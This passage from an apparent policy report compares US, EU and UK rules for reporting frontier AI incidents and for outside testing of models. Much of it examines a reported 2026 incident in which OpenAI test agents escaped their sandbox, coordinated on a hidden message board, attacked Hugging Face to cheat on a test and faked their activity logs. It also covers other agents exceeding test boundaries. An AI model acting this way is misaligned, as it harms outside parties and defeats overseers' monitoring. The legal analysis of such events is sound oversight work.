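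Signatories have some discretion too. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticises the Code for leaving open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. Two companies could disagree, for example, about how much property damage is serious.

### Deadlines and recipients

| Regime | Incident | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | OES |
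| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | DFS office |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours from discovery of the risk | Police or another appropriate authority |
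| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |

California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident, but SB 53 doesn't explain what counts as discovery. Suppose a company knows that someone has stolen its weights and that a stolen model has injured a person, but hasn't established that the model was its own. It could argue that it hasn't yet discovered an incident.

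That argument is much weaker in New York. Under the RAISE Act's reporting section, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours can start either when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has happened or when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. A reasonable belief normally comes before a formal determination, so it should usually set the deadline.

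The Act joins these two starting points with "or" and doesn't specify that the earlier one counts. A court would probably reject a company's claim that it can wait for its own determination, since the reasonable-belief clause would then have almost no effect. Illinois avoids the problem by using reasonable belief alone. In both states, a company that already has the facts can't extend its deadline by postponing the executives' meeting to discuss them.

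The short deadline was one of the concessions New York's legislators won from Governor Hochul. According to Route Fifty, her proposal gave companies 15 days, as in California, and required them to report only incidents that had definitely taken place.

The 24-hour rule has an odd gap because it covers an imminent danger only if the event already meets the definition of a critical safety incident. If thieves stole a model's weights and announced that they would use them in an attack the next day, the theft would not yet meet that definition because it would not have injured anyone. Read literally, these laws would not require the developer to warn the police. The developer almost certainly would warn them, but lawmakers presumably wrote the rule for this kind of emergency.

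Under the Code, a company has two days to report a failure of critical infrastructure, such as a power failure, and ten days to report a death. In both cases, a reasonable suspicion that the model was responsible is enough to trigger the duty to report. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains in its example of damage to critical infrastructure. The infrastructure deadline is probably shorter because officials may still be able to limit a failure before it spreads, whereas investigators may need longer to connect a model with a death.

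These deadlines bind only signatories. For other providers, the AI Act requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. A non-signatory that took 14 days to report a death would have trouble defending the delay, because signatories have committed to report one within ten days.

### What the reports contain

A state report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a brief description, and the official forms must also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to. A company in New York has only 72 hours to investigate and may know little when it files, so the lack of required follow-up matters more there than in California.

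The Code requires reports in stages. According to act legal, the initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, and the available evidence of the model's involvement. It also explains what the company is doing about the incident and what the company recommends the authorities do. The company must record anything that is still unknown. It then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

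The final report adds a root cause analysis, which must describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Companies can group similar incidents into one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest incident. They must keep their records for at least five years.

On 4 November 2025, the European Commission published a template for these reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the template as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice, and a company's lawyers may too, since a root-cause analysis could contain the evidence a regulator needs to prove a breach.

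In all three states, members of the public can also report incidents through the same channel as developers. This could help when a hospital, a customer or an outside security researcher notices an incident before the company does. Officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. An outsider may also find it hard to show that an event qualifies, because the evidence will often be on the developer's servers. In the EU, Article 55 requires providers to report incidents but creates no equivalent channel for the public.

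### Stolen weights with no injury

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model in 2027 from a large developer that has signed the Code and operates in the EU and all three states. The model does not contribute to the theft, and nobody is hurt. The timeline assumes that the four-weekly updates are counted from the initial report.

| Day | What happens | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Security staff discover the theft | The Code's five-day period starts; no state deadline starts |
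| 3 | 72 hours have passed | None due in New York or Illinois |
| 5 | The investigation continues | Initial report due at the AI Office |
| 15 | California's 15 days would have ended | None due in California |
| 33 | The investigation continues | First update due at the AI Office |
| 50 | The company resolves the incident | The 60-day period for the final report starts |
| 110 | The 60 days end | Final report due at the AI Office |

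No state deadline ever starts, not even the 24-hour one, because the theft has not resulted in death or injury. The company could warn state officials voluntarily, and other laws might require it to report the intrusion.

This would change if, on day 70, the company learned that criminals had disabled a hospital's computers, apparently using the stolen model, and that a patient had been seriously harmed. If the evidence supported a reasonable belief that the theft had led to the injury, the company would have to report it in New York and Illinois by day 73. Under the Code, the company would have a separate 15-day deadline, day 85, to report the harm to the patient.

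California's deadline would be harder to determine. If investigators confirmed on day 90 that the criminals had used the stolen copy, the company could argue that it discovered the critical safety incident only then. On that reading, its report to OES would be due on day 105, 100 days after the AI Office should have been told about the theft.

Earlier versions of the state laws would have produced a different timeline. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, as described in a California Legislature analysis, the company would have had to report unauthorised access to weights to the Attorney General by day 15, whether or not the access injured anyone. Under an early New York State Senate version of the RAISE bill, the company would have had to report stolen weights to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services within 72 hours (day 3) if the theft gave "demonstrable evidence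 of an increased risk of critical harm".

### Should developers report near misses?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Earlier bills in both states covered more near misses than the final laws do. Besides stolen weights, the New York bill listed a model acting without a user's request, a critical failure of the developer's controls, and unauthorised use of a model, but each counted only if it met the same requirement of increased risk. California's July version covered any use of deception by a model against the developer's controls, except in a test for deception, whether or not it increased catastrophic risk.

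According to the California Legislature's analysis, lawmakers made late changes to satisfy opponents, including limiting some categories of reportable incidents to those that "actually result in harm". New York then copied the narrower list.

There are good practical reasons for a narrow list. Large companies constantly face attempted intrusions, and their models often do things nobody asked for. If the law required a report whenever such an event suggested greater risk, companies would have to make many uncertain judgements against a short deadline. Cautious ones would report trivial events, and a small state office might miss the important report among hundreds of others. Each report could also give the government a description of a security weakness that someone might steal or leak.

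But a law that requires reports only after harm may produce very little information. Disasters on the scale of catastrophic risk are rare, so OES could go years without a report and then receive one after many people had been killed or seriously injured. This fits badly with California's own reasons for the law. According to the findings in SB 53, timely reporting lets the government respond if models develop advanced capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public", but much of the opportunity to respond may have passed by the time a threat has caused an injury.

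The Code takes a middle position on near misses. Apart from security breaches, most don't require their own incident report. But after a serious incident, the company must report any patterns from its monitoring that are plausibly connected to it, which can include data on earlier near misses. According to act legal, the Commission wants companies to start collecting this information before an incident happens, because the early signs are often scattered and easily overwritten. A near miss can also require a company to update its Model Report, so the AI Office may learn of some that never lead to harm.

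The states already require developers to report deceptive models even if no one has been hurt. The case for applying the same rule to stolen weights seems even clearer, because a theft is easier to define than deception and presumably happens much less often than a minor failure of controls. The developer also can't get the copies back, so an early warning may be the only useful thing it can give the authorities. New York's DFS office could probably add such thefts under its power to consider further reporting requirements, while California and Illinois would probably need to amend their laws.

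## How do the regimes apply to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. That conclusion may be wrong, because OpenAI's agents appear to have deceived the company that was testing them. The EU Code of Practice probably did require a report. California has since sued OpenAI under two general laws rather than SB 53.

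### The attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal cybersecurity test on its models. The models worked as agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one. Their test environment should have had no internet access, but some of them got out of it and attacked Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack.

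OpenAI said the agents were trying to get secret information that would help them cheat on the test, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The agents had fewer safeguards than usual because OpenAI thought they were contained. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. It announced the incident on 21 July.

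METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated with OpenAI's permission and published their findings in late August. According to METR, the agents faked parts of their activity logs. This is probably the most important fact for deciding whether the state laws apply.

### The four kinds of incident in SB 53

The table compares the attack with the four kinds of critical safety incident. The answers are readings of the statute, not official findings.

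| Kind of incident | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury | No, because there was no known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Probably not; a cyberattack without human oversight is a listed route, but the damage seems far below $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No; OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
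| Deception of the developer, outside a test designed to elicit it, that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably yes |

The deception category requires no injury, but it has three other conditions. First, the model must deceive its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Faked activity logs seem to meet this condition, since developers use logs to see what their agents have done.

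The second condition excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. This exclusion applies only to the deception category, so it is narrower than Mission Local's description of SB 53 as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI was testing cybersecurity skills. It could argue that a hacking test with reduced safeguards is designed to elicit attempts to get around controls, but eliciting hacking is different from eliciting the falsification of a developer's records.

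OpenAI's best defence is probably to dispute the third condition, that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Breaking into one company is a long way from causing $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could also argue that the danger came from the break-in and that the faked logs added little. But concealment gives an attack more time to spread, and the agents had shown that they could cooperate against a real target. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, and said it was evidence that, without proper safeguards, agents could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody had directed.

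The attack seems to have been reportable once OpenAI knew about the logs. If it knew by 21 July, the 15-day reporting period would have ended by 5 August.

OES reached the opposite conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why the deception category didn't apply. Snow spoke before METR published its findings about the logs, so he may not have known about them.

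A court could disagree with OES, but a company that had relied on the agency's view would have a sympathetic case. A developer that discovers faked logs next year can also cite the agency's position on this incident as a reason not to report them.

### Would New York's or Illinois's law have made a difference?

Neither the RAISE Act nor Illinois's SB 315 was in force in July. If they had been, the answer would again have depended on the deception, because both use California's four categories.

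The deadline would have been 72 hours instead of 15 days. If OpenAI had enough facts for a reasonable belief on 21 July, it would have had to report by 24 July.

New York's law covers only models with a connection to the state. GPT-5.6 would presumably qualify through its customers there, but the unreleased model would need some other connection, such as engineers using it from a New York office.

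Earlier versions of the laws would probably have made more difference. The early New York bill counted some events as incidents even if no one was injured, provided they showed an increased risk of critical harm. The attack fits two of these: a model acting without a user's request, and a critical failure of the developer's controls. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, the faked logs alone would probably have counted as an incident.

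Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has an interest in saying so, since he wrote the bill and is running for Congress partly on AI safety. But his claim is more plausible because early drafts of the laws that followed SB 1047 also covered dangerous behaviour that had not yet injured anyone.

### The EU's rules and the unreleased model

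The AI Act's duties should cover GPT-5.6 if OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market, because a provider has to manage a model's risks throughout its life, including during internal tests.

The unreleased model is harder to classify. It might fall under the Act's exclusion for research and development, but the European Commission reads that exclusion narrowly if the company intends to sell the model, as OpenAI presumably did. Recital 115 of the Act also refers to serious incidents caused by a model's development or use. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion is in the Act itself, while the Commission's guidelines don't bind a court. This dispute would matter most if the attack had involved only the unreleased model.

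Even if the Act covers both models, the attack doesn't clearly meet its definition of a serious incident. Nobody is known to have died or suffered serious harm to their health. Hugging Face is important to software developers but is hard to classify as critical infrastructure, and the disruption doesn't appear to have been irreversible. The break-in might count as serious harm to property. If the agents obtained personal data, it might also count as a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights.

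The Code, which OpenAI signed in 2025, is clearer. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and expressly includes cyberattacks. An attack by hundreds of agents over more than two days would probably count as serious. OpenAI knew by 21 July at the latest that its models were involved, so its initial report was due at the AI Office by 26 July. This is an interpretation of the Code, not a ruling by the AI Office.

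In the United Kingdom, OpenAI had no comparable duty to tell AISI.

### Did OpenAI file a report?

No public source confirms that OpenAI filed a report with either OES or the AI Office. Mission Local implies that OES received none by contrasting the state's reporting system with how the details came out, through OpenAI and the investigators it let in. But California keeps incident reports confidential, so OES could have received a report without any public record of it.

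Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed over the summer that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

### Investigations under general laws

State officials soon began asking OpenAI for information without relying on frontier AI laws. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The state attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, listed the records at issue, including everything about the unreleased model, any internal investigation and how OpenAI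 discovered the intrusion. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, announced in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

At least 12 of the 15 states have no frontier AI statute, but their requests were far broader than the short report that SB 53 requires. However, a subpoena takes longer to produce information, and a company can contest it. An incident report should reach officials while they can still act.

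### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened his own investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in the autumn. On 16 November 2026, he sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The state still has to prove the allegations in Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and no court had ruled on them when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described the case.

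The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI told the public it had strict controls and constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies. The complaint describes other incidents, including attacks on code databases and foreign government health databases, and one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

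OpenAI allegedly told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, though Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" could suggest otherwise. The number alone doesn't show how many of the cases were serious and how many were trivial.

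The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that the state was targeting one company over a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He also said it had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office. In the parts of the statement quoted by the press, he doesn't address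 the figure of 80.

### The two legal claims

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is for public nuisance, which under California law must affect a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

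The claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim. According to NPR, OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The state can compare that admission with the company's earlier assurances. To prove nuisance, the state must show that the problem reaches well beyond one hacked company, which is probably why the complaint describes so many other incidents. OpenAI could respond that most of the danger to the public has not materialised.

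Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also requests $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is little for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. The court orders probably matter more to both sides than the penalties, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

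### Why doesn't the suit rest on SB 53?

The complaint has two causes of action, and its title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, since a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. NPR, the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times mention no such argument in their accounts of the suit.

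The best available explanation, which predates the suit, is Politico's reporting that the attack fell outside the state's existing disclosure and enforcement rules, cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). If Bonta had sued over a failure to report, he would also have had to argue against OES, which had publicly said that no report was due.

But that doesn't explain why he left out SB 53's rules against violating a published safety framework and making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The broken policies and false assurances alleged in the complaint resemble breaches of both rules, and SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

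The likely reason is that these breaches are harder to prove. An internal policy may not be part of the published framework, and a vague framework may contain no promise that OpenAI clearly broke. A misleading statement breaches SB 53 only if it concerns catastrophic risk, which has a high threshold of harm, and the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law has a broader test and lets the state seek court orders as well as penalties. These reasons are inferred from the two laws, not given by Bonta's office, which could still try to add an SB 53 claim later.

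### Calls to change the laws

In early September, Wiener joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, in urging the leading companies to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing framework. The companies would negotiate it jointly, and third parties would verify it. KTVU quotes their statement that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They said the pact should not replace legislation, but all three lawmakers, despite having written binding laws, turned to a voluntary agreement for the immediate danger.

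Wiener and Bores also told Mission Local that Governor Newsom had been wrong to veto SB 1047. Newsom's spokesperson replied that the governor had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues expect models to gain unauthorised access to outside systems more often and with greater consequences. They conclude that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

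OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring of frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defines these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger protections to stop models from bypassing a developer's own security.

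SB 53 already covers unreleased models, so extending it to models in training would not be enough to close the gap. The larger problem is that most of its incident categories require someone to have been hurt. OpenAI's definition would remove that condition for attacks on outsiders, and the Hugging Face attack would clearly meet the definition. But the proposal as quoted requires companies to monitor for such conduct and does not expressly require them to report it to the state. The proposal would also leave out the incident in which agents took over some of OpenAI's own systems, because no third party was involved.

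## Who outside the company examines the models?

Most outside examination of frontier models depends on the developer's consent, even when a government does it. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many leading models before release, always with the developer's consent. Compulsory examination exists in the EU and will begin in Illinois in 2028, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether outsiders took part.

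### How AISI gets access

AISI's access dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies agreed there to a voluntary scheme that let government institutes test new models before release, according to The Press and Journal, a Scottish newspaper. Parliament never put the scheme into law. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, says the institute has "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers".

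The arrangements also cover work on safeguards. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary projects with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which specialists in attacking AI systems look for weaknesses that the companies can fix. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, notes that AISI had earlier highlighted the "deep system access" developers gave it. Such access matters because an ordinary customer sees only what gets past a model's refusals and filters, while a tester who can switch some of these off learns what an attacker could do after defeating them.

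Google DeepMind's memorandum of understanding with the UK AI Security Institute focuses on foundational research in safety and security (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*).

Companies have a practical reason to cooperate, since AISI finds faults in their products before criminals do. The opinion article *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. This cooperation is probably the best argument for voluntary testing, because if every fault could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers would want to limit what the testers saw.

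### What AISI tests and publishes

AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during cyber tests between 25 and 28 July 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The actions occurred in 10 of the 122 test runs, or about 8%. Some agents crossed the boundaries of the test and reached real systems, but AISI identified no resulting real-world harm.

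eWeek links the risks to the test conditions, which included internet access, tools, credentials and reduced safeguards, so the 8% does not estimate how often these models misbehave for ordinary customers. Those conditions are hard to avoid, because a test without them may miss what a model can do. The runs took place two weeks after OpenAI's agents escaped from a separate test, so government testers seem to face the same containment problem as the companies.

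AISI also publishes its tools. Independent evaluators and several other national institutes already use Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. At the end of November, AISI published a letter briefing Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, AISI says in the letter that it is "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warns that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them.

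No statute specifies what AISI must publish or how a developer must respond to its findings. If AISI's staff found a week before a launch that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon, they could tell the company and alert ministers, but they could not delay the release or fine the company for going ahead. AISI also has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

### The dispute over access in September 2026

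Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. ITPro reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. De Zoete told the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official as saying this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*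 reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

The administration then changed its mind, ending the interruption after 17 days. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The White House reportedly only made a request, and AISI can't do more than that either. But the US government can. According to CSIS, it had already issued an export control directive on 12 June that blocked non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable.

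A British statute might not have solved this problem. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in the UK, which would help with a company that preferred not to cooperate. But a company under an American order to keep its model in the US would have to obey the order and stay out of the British market.

### Will the UK legislate?

The UK had no frontier AI statute at the start of December 2026. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out making it a legal requirement.

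*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes the UK government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. A package of AI security measures followed in October, including what *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) calls "tweaks to legislation", well short of a new regime. The government has been more willing to spend money. It promised AISI another £120 million that month, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

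On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. One of its four principles would be that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. British law does not require such checks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he also offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation.

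The same statement includes a promise to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill covers essential services such as health and energy, as well as data centres and managed IT providers, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If a developer's agents broke into a British hospital, the bill as described would place duties on the hospital more clearly than on the developer.

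### CAISI and the June 2026 executive order

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose agreements with five developers are also voluntary. These agreements let CAISI assess a model's capabilities and its implications for national security before the public can use it. In a memorandum signed in 2024, the two institutes planned to exchange staff and information and carry out joint tests.

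The White House briefly considered a stronger measure after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would allow the release of models with major security implications only "after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June was only voluntary, and it sets no compute threshold. According to the commentary on Mondaq, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models the order covers.

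CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report that calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But most of the leading developers are American, and September's events suggest that they will put their own government's wishes before a British agency's.

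### Where outside examination is compulsory

| Regime | Examiner | Who chooses the examiner | Can the developer lawfully refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AISI | The government | Yes |
| US federal agreements | CAISI | The government | Yes |
| California and New York | Any third party | The developer | Yes, if it discloses how far outsiders were involved |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Independent auditor | The developer | No |
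| EU Code | Independent external evaluators | The developer | Only under two exceptions |
| AI Act, Article 92 | AI Office, or experts it appoints | The Commission | No |

According to Mondaq, the auditor in Illinois's annual audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer selects the auditor and presumably pays it, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

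A developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit report, within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General get the full report only if they ask for it, so officials might never read a critical report unless they routinely ask for them.

Signatories of the EU Code must test a model themselves and also have independent outsiders evaluate it. According to CSIS, a company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. Under the Code, the company should search early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

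The second exception could greatly weaken the rule while qualified evaluators are scarce, especially since the company initially judges who is qualified. Industry still objected to the requirement, and Yoshua Bengio replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office the legal power, which AISI lacks, to evaluate a model itself. The office can do so if the documents it has obtained do not settle whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation, demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a provider that refuses.

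Article 92 lets the AI Office investigate when something looks wrong, but the Act does not require the office to test each model before release. AISI may therefore see a model before launch that the AI Office never examines. Testing also takes more expertise than reading reports, so the staff shortage that worried the Code's drafters could limit how often the office uses Article 92.

In California and New York, a large developer can lawfully state in its transparency report that no outside evaluators took part. A developer that had given the UK's AISI early access for testing could presumably mention that in the report.

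### Why did SB 53 gain an audit requirement and then lose it?

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party audits of a developer's risk assessments and safeguards before a model's release, according to the California State Assembly, but it was vetoed. SB 53 had no audit requirement when Senator Wiener introduced it. CSIS reports that one was added in July 2025 and removed before the final text.

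The addition came a few weeks after *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which bases its principles on "trust but verify". An audit was the obvious way to verify.

The requirement lasted about two months. Lawmakers removed it when they narrowed the bill in response to opponents' objections, and CSIS sees its removal as a sign that nobody had agreed on what role outside evaluators should play. New York's original audit clause met fierce opposition too. Newsom's veto of the previous bill may also have made Wiener cautious, although Lawfare, a site on law and security, reports that Newsom objected to that bill's blanket restrictions and its poor fit with the pace of technological change.

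In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment of AI, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess models for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. As CIO Dive describes them, the laws help create a supply of trustworthy auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one.

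### Does SB 53 lack verification?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. The state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, so it will probably catch only egregious breaches. The group cites the California Report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient", which the report illustrated with the tobacco industry's success in distorting what the public knew. The group also quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

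Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly rates the law's accountability provisions as "vague", partly because they include no independent audit. The Hugging Face attack gives this criticism some support, since no state official could have used SB 53 to demand the access that OpenAI gave METR.

The objection to audits is that neither the auditors nor their standards are ready. Accountants have spent generations agreeing on how to examine a company's books, but no comparable standards exist for examining a frontier developer's safety framework. The warning by Ziosi and colleagues against entrenching the wrong methods applies to audits too. A premature audit could do harm, since a favourable report on a vague framework might reassure people about a dangerous model.

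Some evidence from outside California supports this reply. The EU Code makes an exception for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators, which would be unnecessary if such evaluators were plentiful. Burnham has asked AISI to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, which suggests that governments are still discussing them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the UK's national accreditation body certify firms that evaluate models, so that buyers would have a list of reliable evaluators.

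But the reply is much stronger against some kinds of outside examination than others. An evaluator needs rare expertise and methods that are still developing to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor checking whether a company followed its own framework mostly needs access to records and staff. If the framework is specific enough, an experienced auditor could already determine whether the company ran the tests it promised before the release and whether the right executive saw the results.

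SB 53 mainly requires a company to follow its own framework, so a compliance audit would have suited it well. California could have kept that audit in 2025 and left compulsory model testing until the science was better. The political obstacle also looks smaller now than it did then. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, which includes an audit requirement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included auditing and independent evaluators among the principles for legislation he proposed in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK.

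Waiting for auditors to be ready is also circular, because few firms will train people to audit frontier developers until developers are required to hire auditors. Illinois addressed this by passing its requirement in 2026 but delaying it until 2028. If the profession has not agreed on standards by then, the first few audits will largely determine what "generally accepted" means.

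## How are employees who report dangers protected?

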